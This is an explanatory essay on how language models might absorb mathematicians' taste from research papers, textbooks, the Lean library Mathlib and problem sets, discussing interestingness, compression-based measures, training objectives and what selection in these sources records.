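# Human mathematical taste absorbed by language models through papers, formal libraries and benchmarks

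## Mathematical taste and the material language models learn from

A computer can list true mathematical statements without end by starting from the axioms and applying the rules of inference in every possible way. Newell, Shaw and Simon discussed this procedure in 1957 as the "British Museum algorithm". Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. Human mathematicians record only a small fraction of what is true, and they select it using mathematical taste, the ability to judge which problems, theorems, definitions and proofs are worth attention. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what mathematicians have written, so they may absorb some of this taste along with the theorems.

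*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, a program that searched plane geometry for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores and found 6.7 billion theorems. A former olympiad gold medallist and a student from the Chinese national team reviewed a batch of the early output by hand. The group then submitted ten problems to two competitions. One competition used one of them and the other shortlisted two. Nobody looked at most of the 6.7 billion theorems, so they may include many more good problems, but the group had no reliable automatic way to find them.

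### Taste and interestingness

Apart from palindromes and numbers ending in zero, the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089). This fact is dull because a computer can settle it by trying every case, it depends on writing numbers in base ten, and little follows from it. By contrast, much of number theory starts from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved this in a few lines by showing that the product of any finite list of primes, plus one, has a prime factor missing from the list.

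John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, thought that mathematicians choose problems and measure success by criteria that are "mainly aesthetical". Theoretical physicists get most of their problems from experiments, whereas a mathematician who meets an obstacle can usually work on something else. Von Neumann thought an elegant theorem should bring many apparently unrelated cases under one simple description. The problem should be easy to state and very hard to approach, until a surprising twist makes part of it easy. If the argument is long, a simple general principle should explain the length. He admitted that he could not prove any of this. But he thought taste mattered a good deal, because a subject that drifts far from its empirical origins can split into "a multitude of insignificant branches" unless neighbouring subjects or people with very good taste keep it in order.

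In the abstract of his 2022 Fields Institute talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tied interest to objective features of how a statement fits into the rest of mathematical knowledge. Such features might give a machine something stable to learn, whereas purely aesthetic preferences might differ too much from person to person. Peter Shor, known for his quantum factoring algorithm, suggested one such feature in a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022). Shor took it as evidence of good taste among the people in one field when an established theorem of theirs turned out to be exactly the tool that another field needed. This was almost the only sure sign he could think of, though it can take decades to arrive.

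Most studies measure something narrower than taste, which is interestingness, or how worthwhile people judge a given result or problem to be. For Gangloff, a result in pure mathematics is interesting if it belongs in a minimal conceptual framework from which people could rebuild existing mathematics. Nobody can measure that directly, so Gangloff looks at which results mathematicians single out, for instance by naming them or stating them in a paper's introduction. This is a sensible proxy with known faults, since an author may feature a theorem for teaching reasons. It also overlaps with the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. Simpler measures do worse. For example, judging depth by how long a proof is relative to its statement would rank some routine computations above Euclid's proof.

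### The material

Language models absorb most of these choices from four kinds of text. Research papers are the largest source, and many of them are on arXiv, an open archive where scientists post articles, often before a journal accepts them. Textbooks arrange settled results for students. Formal libraries are collections of definitions and theorems written so that a computer can check every proof. The main one for the proof-checking language Lean is Mathlib, which volunteers write together and which held around 100,000 theorems according to *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (Yin and Gao, 2025). Problem sets range from school competitions to lists of open research questions, and AI developers use them to train and test models. These sources leave out much of the work mathematicians do. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) complain in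 *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that textbooks and articles rarely show the intermediate conjectures and searches for counterexamples that came before the finished proof.

Some of the formal material no longer comes from people. Yin and Gao turned Mathlib into 4.7 million theorems by applying proof steps to existing statements and keeping each provable intermediate state as a theorem in its own right. One of their examples, for elements *a* and *b* of a group, reads

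(ab)⁻¹ = (ab)⁻¹ · (ab) · (b⁻¹a⁻¹)

This is the textbook rule (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ with an extra factor in the middle that cancels. It is decent practice for a theorem-proving program, but no mathematician would bother to record it. AI systems now write whole formal projects too. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of proofs larger in the AI-written library, compared with 13% in Mathlib. A model that trains on such text picks up the habits of earlier models as well as those of people. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Will Sawin had guessed that provers would train mostly on synthetic data and that their taste would depend on how that data was made.

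### How the models learn from it

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

− Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

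Here xₜ is the token that actually comes next. Each term of the sum is that token's surprisal, which is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of one half and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1024. Researchers use surprisal to measure how expected a theorem's statement is. The formula does not account for importance, so a token in a forgettable lemma counts as much as one in a landmark theorem. If pretraining transmits taste, it does so because people had already selected what to write.

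*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published its training data, describes a typical sequence of training stages. The developers first pretrained the model on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens added many mathematics and coding tasks, and another used long documents. The developers then fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The later stages matter for taste because they can change what a model says about a theorem without adding any mathematical reading.

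In training on verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the answer or proof supplies the reward. A check of this kind has an obvious blind spot. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, had a short script generate, and a computer verify, the identity

Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …)

The equation uses the Gamma function, Euler's identity, the golden ratio φ and the Riemann zeta function, but it reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. The first term on the left equals 1, as does each of the three factors after it, and the right-hand side is 2. Li and colleagues also prove a general result along these lines. Suppose two accounts disagree about which statements are valuable but agree about which are valid. The checker tests only validity, so it returns the same answers whichever account is right. No number of queries can distinguish the two accounts, so information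 about value has to come from examples.

The theorem is about information and sets no limit on computing time, so it may not rule out learning taste from proof-checking alone in practice. Gowers argues in his abstract that, in practice, a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove. A long proof needs well-chosen intermediate steps, so rewarding finished proofs might train some sense of what is worth trying. It is unclear whether this sense would match human taste, since a lemma that helps a particular prover may not interest anyone else. Human choice also affects the training because somebody had to select the problems before the automatic check could run.

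The last tool is the language-model judge, a language model that researchers ask to rate or compare results, problems or ideas. Gangloff gave theorems with their names removed to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked how significant working mathematicians would consider them. Because the model was asked to predict other people's opinions, a good score shows that it can anticipate mathematicians' judgments, but does not show what it would pursue if left to choose.

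### Three readings of "a model of the mathematical community"

The claim that a language model is a model of the mathematical community can mean at least three things of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the model's outputs resemble what mathematicians chose to write. One sign of this would be that the model predicts the results mathematicians favour better than it predicts other results. Gangloff found that, other things being equal, people were less likely to have singled out a theorem in Mathlib if its statement had high surprisal for a general language model, meaning that the model predicted it poorly. Familiarity alone could produce the same pattern, because people repeat and imitate well-known statements.

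On a stronger reading, the model can predict what mathematicians will value, including in cases that postdate its training. Success on new work would be evidence of this. Gangloff tested the judge on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release, and in effect asked it to pick out the theorems that authors had stated in their introductions. It did slightly better than on papers from 2010 to 2018. Gangloff attributes the improvement to gaps in the older source files, so it doesn't show that new papers are easier, but a model that had only memorised the old papers should have done worse on the new ones.

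On the strongest reading, the language model represents mathematicians as agents with beliefs, aims and weaknesses, and can use that knowledge for other purposes. Evidence for this would be abilities beyond ranking theorems, such as predicting which false step in a proof a tired referee would miss. Good rankings alone cannot establish it. Gangloff also fitted a plain weighted sum of measurements, including the length of the statement and the depth of the chain of results beneath it. This sum contains no representation of mathematicians, yet it predicted their choices about as well as the judge did for two of the three kinds of selection in Mathlib.

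### The general web

One difficulty affects nearly all the evidence. Almost every language model in these studies also trained on the general web, so its taste may come from blogs, news stories and encyclopedias and owe little to mathematical texts. The web part usually starts from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, regularly archives billions of pages. *SwaFlow* (2026) gives the composition of Dolma 3 Mix, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3:

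| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.07% |
| Scientific PDFs | 13.57% |
| Code | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 0.86% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.04% |

The arXiv row covers other sciences besides mathematics, and some of the PDFs are surely mathematical. The exact share of research mathematics is therefore unknown, but it is small. The previous model in the series relied even more on the web, which supplied over 95% of its roughly 3.9 trillion tokens, while arXiv supplied about half a percent, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents a model built for mathematics and web search, but web data is still the largest source in both stages of its general pretraining. In the two Metis-1.6 models described in *Think Twice* (2026), formal proofs and competition mathematics appear in a final phase that makes up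 5% of the tokens and also contains technical prose and reference documentation.

Developers do this because mathematical text is scarce. Yin and Gao put the Mathlib data used to train one earlier prover at 57 million tokens, and consider it impractical to expect good performance from a language model trained on so little. The arXiv portion of Dolma 3 is roughly a thousand times larger, at about 55 billion tokens, but still makes up less than 1% of the corpus.

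The web contains many explicit opinions about mathematics. Woit's post, for example, quotes von Neumann on taste at length, and one reader's comment lists the values that mathematicians would have to pass on to a machine, including simplicity, generality and the ability to connect different areas. A model trained on enough pages like that could produce the right adjectives, and perhaps sensible ratings, without having learned anything from the theorems. Mathematicians write many of these pages, so the model's taste could still be theirs, but it would come from what they say they value, which may differ from what they choose to prove.

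Gangloff's precautions deal with part of the problem. Hiding a theorem's name makes its reputation harder to recognise, and using papers newer than the model ensures that it has not memorised them. Neither step removes general opinions the model picked up online, such as the idea that classification theorems are important. Outsiders often cannot inspect the training text, because many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that define it, but keep the data private. *From Tokens To Agents* warns that open weights do not mean open data.

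Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a clear exception to the rule about web training. They trained the language model inside their geometry prover, AlphaGeometry, from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs that a program had generated from random starting points. The training data contained no web pages or human proofs. Most of the theorems lacked the symmetry typical of human ones, and none of them matched any of the 30 olympiad problems in the test set. AlphaGeometry shows that a prover can become very good at olympiad geometry without human text, but it cannot show where a chatbot's taste comes from, because its training data left out both the web and mathematicians' choices. To separate those two influences, someone would have to train a model from scratch on human mathematical writing alone.

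## Why predicting human mathematics could teach a model what mathematicians value

During pretraining, a model improves only by predicting the next token more accurately, so any taste it picks up at this stage has to help with prediction. Knowing which kinds of statement mathematicians bother to write down would help. Working out who is writing would also help, because different mathematicians make different choices.

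### Selection

Most true mathematical statements are worthless. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) show how quickly such statements multiply, using a deliberately trivial procedure that starts with *k* true statements, joins every pair with "and", and repeats this with the new statements. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, so ten statements become about 10³² after five rounds. A predictor that assigned equal probability to all of these would have a surprisal of about 106 bits on each. If mathematicians wrote only one in a million of them, a predictor that had learned which ones would have a surprisal about 20 bits lower per statement.

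In general, a model's average surprisal on human text is

H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of what people write and q is the model's distribution. H(p) is the unpredictability of human choices, which no model can remove. D(p ‖ q) is the penalty for a mismatch between the two distributions, and it is zero only when they are the same. Training reduces the penalty, so it pushes the model towards the human pattern of selection. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, accordingly treat a trained language model as an estimate of the probability that a person could have written a given passage.

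This is hard to dispute, but it supports only the weakest reading of "a model of the community", that the model's outputs resemble what mathematicians chose to write. The probability that someone writes a statement is a poor measure of its value. Many textbooks state that the sum of two even numbers is even, while a deep new theorem may appear only once. The corpus also contains almost no rejected statements, and a statement's absence doesn't show whether mathematicians found it dull, failed to prove it or never thought of it.

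Passages in which authors rank their own results are more informative about what mathematicians value. To predict the text after "our main theorem is", a model has to learn which results authors consider most important. Such passages are a small part of mathematical writing, so they contribute little to the total surprisal.

In a comment on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Eric Lehman wrote that a powerful model, pushed hard enough to imitate mathematical writing, would presumably begin to mimic some of the thinking behind it. He suggested that a model could even develop better taste than any human, because it has read about far more of the mathematics that turned out to be useful. Mimicking that thinking requires more than matching the overall statistics of the corpus, since the thinking belongs to individual authors.

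### Two schools

Suppose that two schools of mathematicians write equal shares of a corpus. At a certain point in an argument, the next lemma is of type 1 with probability 0.9 if the author belongs to the first school, and with probability 0.2 if the author belongs to the second. A predictor that ignores the school should give type 1 a probability of 0.55, and its average surprisal is

−0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.99 bits

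If a predictor is told which school a lemma comes from, it averages 0.47 bits on the first school's lemmas and 0.72 bits on the second's, or about 0.60 bits overall.

A language model can use earlier lemmas to infer which school a text comes from. By Bayes' rule, one lemma of type 1 raises the probability of the first school from 50% to 82%. The probability that the next lemma is also of type 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.77. Encoding the second lemma takes about 0.81 bits, averaged over both possible types of first lemma. If the first three lemmas are all of type 1, the first school is 99% likely.

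Having to infer the school adds at most one bit to a model's total loss, because a choice between two equally likely schools contains only one bit of information. Over a paper with 20 such lemmas, the loss is 19.9 bits for a model that ignores the school, 11.9 for one that knows it from the start, and at most 12.9 for one that infers it along the way. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring the school.

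Knowing the school helps much less when the schools are more alike. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it saves only about 0.007 bits per lemma. Real differences in taste may be closer to this case, since Gangloff found no differences in taste between subfields and only small ones between individual authors. Differences in notation and subject matter are much larger, so learning them improves a model's predictions more.

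Even in the strong version of the example, the model needs only a running tally and doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs or aims. It adds 2.2, which is log₂(0.9/0.2), for each lemma of type 1 and subtracts 3, which is log₂(0.8/0.1), for each lemma of type 2. The total gives the odds between the schools exactly, and those odds determine the best possible predictions. The "schools" could just as well be two publishers with different house styles, or the same people writing about two subjects.

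Representing an aim would help a model with prediction if the aim explained choices in new situations. Suppose the first school prefers type 1 because it wants constructive proofs, which show how to find an object as well as proving that it exists. Then the school should also avoid certain definitions, and drop type 1 if somebody finds a better constructive method. The tally would get these cases wrong. A model that represented the aim could get them right, but training rewards representing it only if the corpus contains enough such cases.

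### Language models as models of agents

The idea behind the example comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these representations influence what the model writes next.

Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles consisted of ten statements from a single author, with no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text and examined its internal state at the fifth token of an article. A linear formula applied to that state identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average state for articles by the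 first type of author, it wrote that author's kind of statement 89% of the time. The second result is more important because it shows that the network used the information it had stored.

Andreas also describes an experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of one unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

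How much this proves depends on what counts as a desire. Andreas defines a belief as a part of the model's state that is highly informative about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but informative about what the agent does. The tally for the two schools nearly qualifies as a desire, since it tracks a fixed preference that predicts which lemma comes next. Andreas accepts that his claim is narrow, and compares these beliefs and goals to those of a program that plans a robot's movements. He also points out that the encyclopedia's authors only list facts at random, whereas real people write for a purpose. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a model could track a mathematician's preferences, but do not show that it understands the reasons for them.

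### Why finding proofs might require taste

Timothy Gowers's argument gives another reason for a model to acquire taste, one that doesn't depend on imitation. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022) describes his research programme as an attempt to explain this. Mathematicians work on a small class of interesting statements whose proofs give real understanding. Gowers wants to know what distinguishes these statements and why people can find their proofs.

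*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside the region: the claim that a long random formula built from true-or-false variables is false under every assignment of values. The claim is easy to write down, but complexity theorists believe that for a typical formula, the shortest proof is exponentially long and amounts to trying every assignment. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and no clever definition would shorten the proof.

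Even inside the region, a prover has to choose well. Gowers (2023) explains that someone trying to derive Q from P often looks for an intermediate statement R that follows from P and implies Q. There may be several candidates, so the mathematician has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Good judgment reduces the number of options at each choice, and these reductions multiply. If a proof needs ten such choices with 20 candidates each, there are about 10¹³ combinations, but a prover that can narrow each choice to two has only 1,024 to try.

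However, this shows only that a prover needs to recognise statements that help with a given goal. In his abstract for the Fields Institute, Gowers makes the broader claim that being good at proving things and knowing what is worth proving are closely linked. This claim is more convincing for a system that builds up a theory over time, because such a system must decide which results to keep for problems nobody has posed yet. Usefulness for those problems is much closer to what mathematicians mean by interest. Bengio and Whitammer note that people also change their goals as they work, by adding an assumption or proving something more general. Efforts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, led to modern algebraic number theory.

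Systems that receive their goals from people don't test the broader claim. Barkeshli and colleagues mention First Proof, a set of ten problems that expert mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. AI systems solved most of them within a week. Mathematicians had already decided that these statements were worth proving, so the results give little evidence about whether the systems could have made that decision.

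Gowers was responding to an essay by Akshay Venkatesh, a 2018 Fields medalist. Venkatesh imagines a program called ℵ(0), or "Alephzero", that teaches itself school and university mathematics and does every exercise in the *Graduate Texts in Mathematics* series. Mathematicians then download copies to use in their research, and the essay considers what happens over the next decade. Gowers reports that Venkatesh, like him, relates interest to objective features of mathematics, although the abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, describes the essay as drawing attention to what sounds like a social process, in which mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach consensus. The abstract of another reply to Venkatesh, given at the Collège de France, predicts that computers' value judgments, "just like our own", will reflect objective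 properties of the network of mathematical statements.

Predicting human mathematics may not teach a model what mathematicians value, because those values vary between people and over time. According to the abstract on tacit knowledge, the full work will give examples of how the valuation of mathematical work has changed over time and between groups, especially in debates over whether some kinds of proof are better than others. On a chat forum for Lean users, Mr Proof (2025) quotes Scott Carnahan, who sees no evidence that interestingness is an objective quantity. Carnahan says his own judgments differ substantially from his colleagues' and can change with what he read earlier in the day.

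Even if a theorem's value is objective, opinions about it can be unstable because people estimate it badly. The value itself can also change, because a theorem's place in known mathematics changes as the subject grows. In a later essay, Venkatesh discusses how reasoning machines might change the conceptual language of mathematics. If they do, the place of many theorems would change, and today's taste would be a worse guide to their value.

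### Interest as compression

Compression is the objective feature that researchers have worked out in most detail. On this view, a theorem or definition is valuable because it makes other mathematics shorter. A model's preferences could then match human taste without any information about mathematicians, since both would depend on the same mathematical structure.

Decimal notation shows how much a few definitions can shorten an expression. Writing 999,999 in tally marks takes 999,999 marks. With five extra symbols, for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand, it takes only 54, nine of each of the six symbols. Aksenov and colleagues attribute this saving to how slowly the number of different expressions grows with their length. For tallies of several kinds of mark, the number grows only as a fixed power of the length, and a few abbreviations can shorten the expressions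 enormously. If symbols can be strung together in any order, the number grows exponentially, and a similarly small vocabulary shortens the hardest strings by at most a constant factor.

They then looked for the same pattern in Mathlib. The written length of an entry stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. With every definition written out in full, each extra layer roughly doubles the length, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols. This is good evidence that human mathematics is highly compressible, but weaker evidence that people value results for their compressibility, because the measurements cover the whole library and do not compare its prized theorems with its routine ones.

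Bengio and Whitammer propose judging a whole library of theorems. A good library takes few bits to describe, and many provable statements lie within some fixed number of steps of it. A new theorem is useful if adding it brings more statements within reach for its length. An ugly variant of a known theorem adds nothing unless it is shorter or helps to prove more. They also suggest looking for surprise. If the system thinks a conjecture has probability p of being true, settling it is expected to yield

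−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, which is 1 bit when p is one half and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Neither measure needs human ratings, though Bengio and Whitammer expect that training on human theorems first would be more efficient. They concede that the library measure is too expensive to compute directly, and suggest approximations such as counting how often a theorem is used.

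Barkeshli and colleagues score individual theorems by their efficiency:

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

Here l(P) is the length of the shortest way to state P. The length of a proof is the total length of all the statements in it, and m(P) is the length of the shortest proof of P. A theorem with a 30-symbol statement and a shortest proof of 6,000 symbols has an efficiency of 200. Quoting such a theorem saves a lot of work. Nobody can compute m(P) over all possible proofs, so any practical version of the measure has to use the proofs people or machines have found so far.

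Aksenov and colleagues define two ratios that anyone can calculate from an existing library:

T₀ = (length of statement and proof with all definitions expanded) / (length as written)

I₀ = (length of proof as written) / (length of statement as written)

Both measures fail in obvious cases. Mathlib's entry for the trivial fact that zero is infinitesimal is 8 tokens long but expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ basic symbols, so its T₀ is enormous. For I₀, Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample that they credit to the logician Sam Buss, the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A huge k can have a very short description, but any proof of the theorem inside the system needs at least about √k symbols. The ratio can therefore be arbitrarily large, although each of these theorems is just one of an endless family.

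Their remedy, I₁, is modeled on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. It uses a random walk through the library, in which each step either moves from a theorem to something its proof uses or jumps to an entry chosen in proportion to a blend of T₀ and I₀. I₁ is the share of time the walk spends at each entry, so it is high for results that compress a lot and for results on which other high-scoring results depend. Aksenov and colleagues leave the comparison with human judgments to future work. Gangloff has since tested a simple ratio of proof length to statement length, which ranked a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above one they had not in only 67% to 69% of pairs.

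Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make interest depend on the learner. Let B be everything the learner knows, in compressed form, and let o be a new object. Write Kʳ(Bo) for the length of the shortest program that produces B followed by o within r steps of computing. If the learner has already spent R steps, its future progress with a larger budget r is

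Kᴿ(Bo) − Kʳ(Bo)

and o is interesting to the extent that the learner can expect this difference to be large. Random noise scores zero because more computing never shortens it, and so does something the learner has already compressed as far as possible. The best case is an object that reveals a shorter description of what the learner already knew. Since nobody can see future progress directly, the learner has to guess from past progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

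On Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account, human taste would suit human learners. They doubt that an AI system should rely on it, because what helps a person learn may not help a system with a different design and different knowledge. Bengio and Whitammer suspect that the human preference for compact abstractions comes partly from our working memory, which holds only a handful of items. A machine with other limits might prefer other theorems. If it still showed human taste, it would probably have learned it from human text.

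### Telling the accounts apart

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest three possible sources of a theorem's importance. The theorem might stand out in the network of everything provable from the axioms, or only within the mathematics that people have developed so far, or people might value it for social and other human reasons. A model could learn to recognise the first kind of importance without any human text. To recognise the second, it would need a human library, but no knowledge of the people who wrote it. The scores T₀, I₀ and I₁ are of the second kind, since they depend on definitions that Mathlib's contributors chose. A match between these scores and a model's ratings would therefore not show that either is independent of human choices.

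To isolate human reasons, one could train two models from scratch on the same theorems and proofs but vary which results the surrounding text praises. Introductions and surveys would favour type 1 results in one corpus and type 2 results in the other. If the models' ratings followed the praise, they would have learned the community's opinions, but if the ratings still agreed, the structure of the mathematics would be the better explanation. Systems that start from axioms offer another test, because they cannot rediscover results that mathematicians consider important by imitating them, though people still chose the axioms.

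Researchers could also calculate compression scores from the mathematics known in 1900, for example, and ask a model to predict which results mathematicians admired then. Because the scores would already account for what was known, a model that predicted the admired results better than the scores did might have learned something about the mathematicians themselves. This would only hold if the model wasn't recalling what it had read about them in histories of mathematics.

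Neglected theorems may be the best test of whether a model responds to mathematical structure or has learned only the community's opinions. Peter Shor's sign of good taste was that a theorem later proves useful in another field. If few people had noticed such a theorem, a model that had learned only opinions would overlook it for as long as mathematicians did, but a model that responded to structure might rate it highly before anyone found a use for it.

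## What papers, libraries and problem sets record of human choices

Language models can learn mathematicians' opinions only from the evidence of them in documents. Some of this evidence is explicit, such as a heading that reads "Main results". Most of it is indirect and comes from people's choices to submit a paper, accept a file into a library or put a problem in a competition. The rules behind these choices vary widely, and several have little to do with taste.

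### Research papers

*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) collected 9.2 million results, 99.5% of them from arXiv. Authors had labelled 3.3 million as lemmas, 2.9 million as theorems, 2.1 million as propositions and 1.0 million as corollaries. By convention, a lemma is a step towards another result, while a theorem matters in its own right. But authors call nearly a third of their results theorems, so the label is a weak sign of importance. A theorem's appearance in the introduction is a better sign, because an author who states it there is telling readers the purpose of the paper.

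Some fields make up a much larger share of the collection than others. The table counts each paper under its first-listed arXiv category, and "results" includes lemmas, propositions and corollaries.

| Field | Results | Papers | Results per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equations | 791,867 | 51,176 | 15.5 |
| Algebraic geometry | 761,230 | 36,350 | 20.9 |
| Combinatorics | 727,514 | 46,929 | 15.5 |
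| Probability | 606,057 | 38,793 | 15.6 |
| Number theory | 550,466 | 32,235 | 17.1 |
| Optimization and control | 298,096 | 28,546 | 10.4 |
| Numerical analysis | 209,943 | 23,450 | 9.0 |
| Category theory | 89,204 | 4,024 | 22.2 |

Combinatorics has 29% more papers than algebraic geometry but fewer results, because algebraic geometers state more results in each paper. A model's training data therefore contains more from some fields partly because of how people in those fields write. The number of papers isn't a reliable measure of how important mathematicians consider a field either, since it also depends on jobs, funding and how long a typical paper takes.

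Conjectures may be a purer sign of interest, because an author publishes them without being able to prove them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) extracted conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and, after two rounds of filtering, had 1,924 that seemed to be open. Most came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, although four other fields, including probability and numerical analysis, had more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry. A model that learns from such papers what makes a good open problem will learn mainly from those three fields.

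Authors also reveal what they value when they praise a proof for explaining why something is true. *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025) compares each field's share of passages containing such praise with its share of papers. A ratio of 1 means that explanation comes up in a field's papers as often as the field's size would suggest. All the ratios lay between 0.75 and 1.35. Logic and set theory had the highest, and probability and statistics the lowest, but both samples were small, with fewer than 100 papers for logic and set theory. The narrow range fits Gangloff's finding that subfields have no distinct tastes.

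### Textbooks

Textbook authors express their judgment through order, emphasis and examples. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* leaves determinants until the end, whereas many courses introduce them early and use them to find eigenvalues. The theorems are largely the same, but the order reflects an opinion about which ideas should support the others. National curricula reflect similar choices. *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, the Lean community's list of undergraduate topics that the library covers, follows the French curriculum. Its linear algebra section starts with abstract vector spaces and quotient spaces.

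Some books, such as *Counterexamples in Topology*, consist almost entirely of chosen examples, and language models seem to have absorbed examples of this kind. Jenne and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models to settle a sample of their conjectures and then to classify the counterexamples they found. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed a model's check, roughly 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest were standard constructions. These are also the easiest counterexamples to find, so the result is only modest evidence of learned habits.

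Openly available textbooks are a lopsided sample. Besides arXiv, Alexander and colleagues used the encyclopedia ProofWiki and six reference texts with accessible source files. The six texts contributed 15,103 results, 84% of them from the Stacks Project, a very long online work on algebraic geometry. This choice made sense for a search engine, but it shows how easily texts can be selected for their convenient format rather than their importance.

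### Mathlib

A model that learns taste from Lean code learns it mostly from one community, the contributors to Mathlib. Mathlib supplies 90.5% of the declarations (named definitions and theorems) in the 25 Lean libraries that *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers. It has grown quickly, and in July 2026 its official statistics listed 281,979 theorems, 133,810 definitions and 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

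Mathlib's coverage differs sharply from arXiv's. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 308,129 declarations from a February 2026 version. About 14% of them (42,094) belong to category theory, which accounts for 1% of arXiv results by first-listed category and about 2% with cross-listings. Part of the excess is practical, because other areas, above all algebraic geometry, use the language of category theory. Statistics arrived late in Mathlib, which had no general definition of convergence in distribution, the notion behind the central limit theorem, until 29 October 2025 (*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, 2026). In a Lean forum post, *What is not yet in mathlib?*, Wang (2025) complains of "extreme variation across subfields".

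The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks whether mathematics departments typically teach or study the material, and whether it falls within the maintainers' interests. Maintainers may struggle to keep code outside their interests working as Lean changes. Contributors disagree about how wide mathlib's scope should be. In a forum thread with Mr Proof, Joseph Myers, who calls himself a maximalist, would admit "anything likely to be reused" and put other known mathematics in an archive.

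*Sequencelib* (2026) records one decision to keep results out of Mathlib. A group had formalised some results about Sylvester's sequence, which begins 2, 3, 7, 43 and in which each term is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. The results came from an exercise in the textbook *Concrete Mathematics*. After a discussion with Mathlib maintainers, the group concluded that the results did not belong there and started a separate library for integer sequences. The same results suited a textbook but not Mathlib, because a good exercise need not be a useful tool.

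Mathlib's reviewers also have firm preferences about how to state a theorem. They want general definitions, weak hypotheses and strong conclusions, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*. The library's calculus, for example, works over the p-adic numbers as well as the real numbers, and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. Research papers and textbooks usually make narrower assumptions suited to their subjects. Many mathematicians admire generality for its own sake, but Mathlib's maintainers favor it largely because a general lemma saves users work and is less likely to need later changes that break other projects. A model that learned to prefer generality from Mathlib would have learned good library design, which only partly overlaps with mathematical taste.

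### What the links between theorems record

When Lean checks a proof, it records everything the proof uses. Li and colleagues turned these records into a network of entries with 8.4 million links. Using only these links, and no information about subject matter, an algorithm grouped closely connected entries together. Its seven largest clusters covered 99.1% of the entries and corresponded roughly to familiar areas such as algebra, analysis and number theory. Logical dependencies alone therefore partly reflect the traditional divisions of mathematics, and a model could learn these divisions without reading any survey articles. The clusters matched Mathlib's own folders only moderately, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

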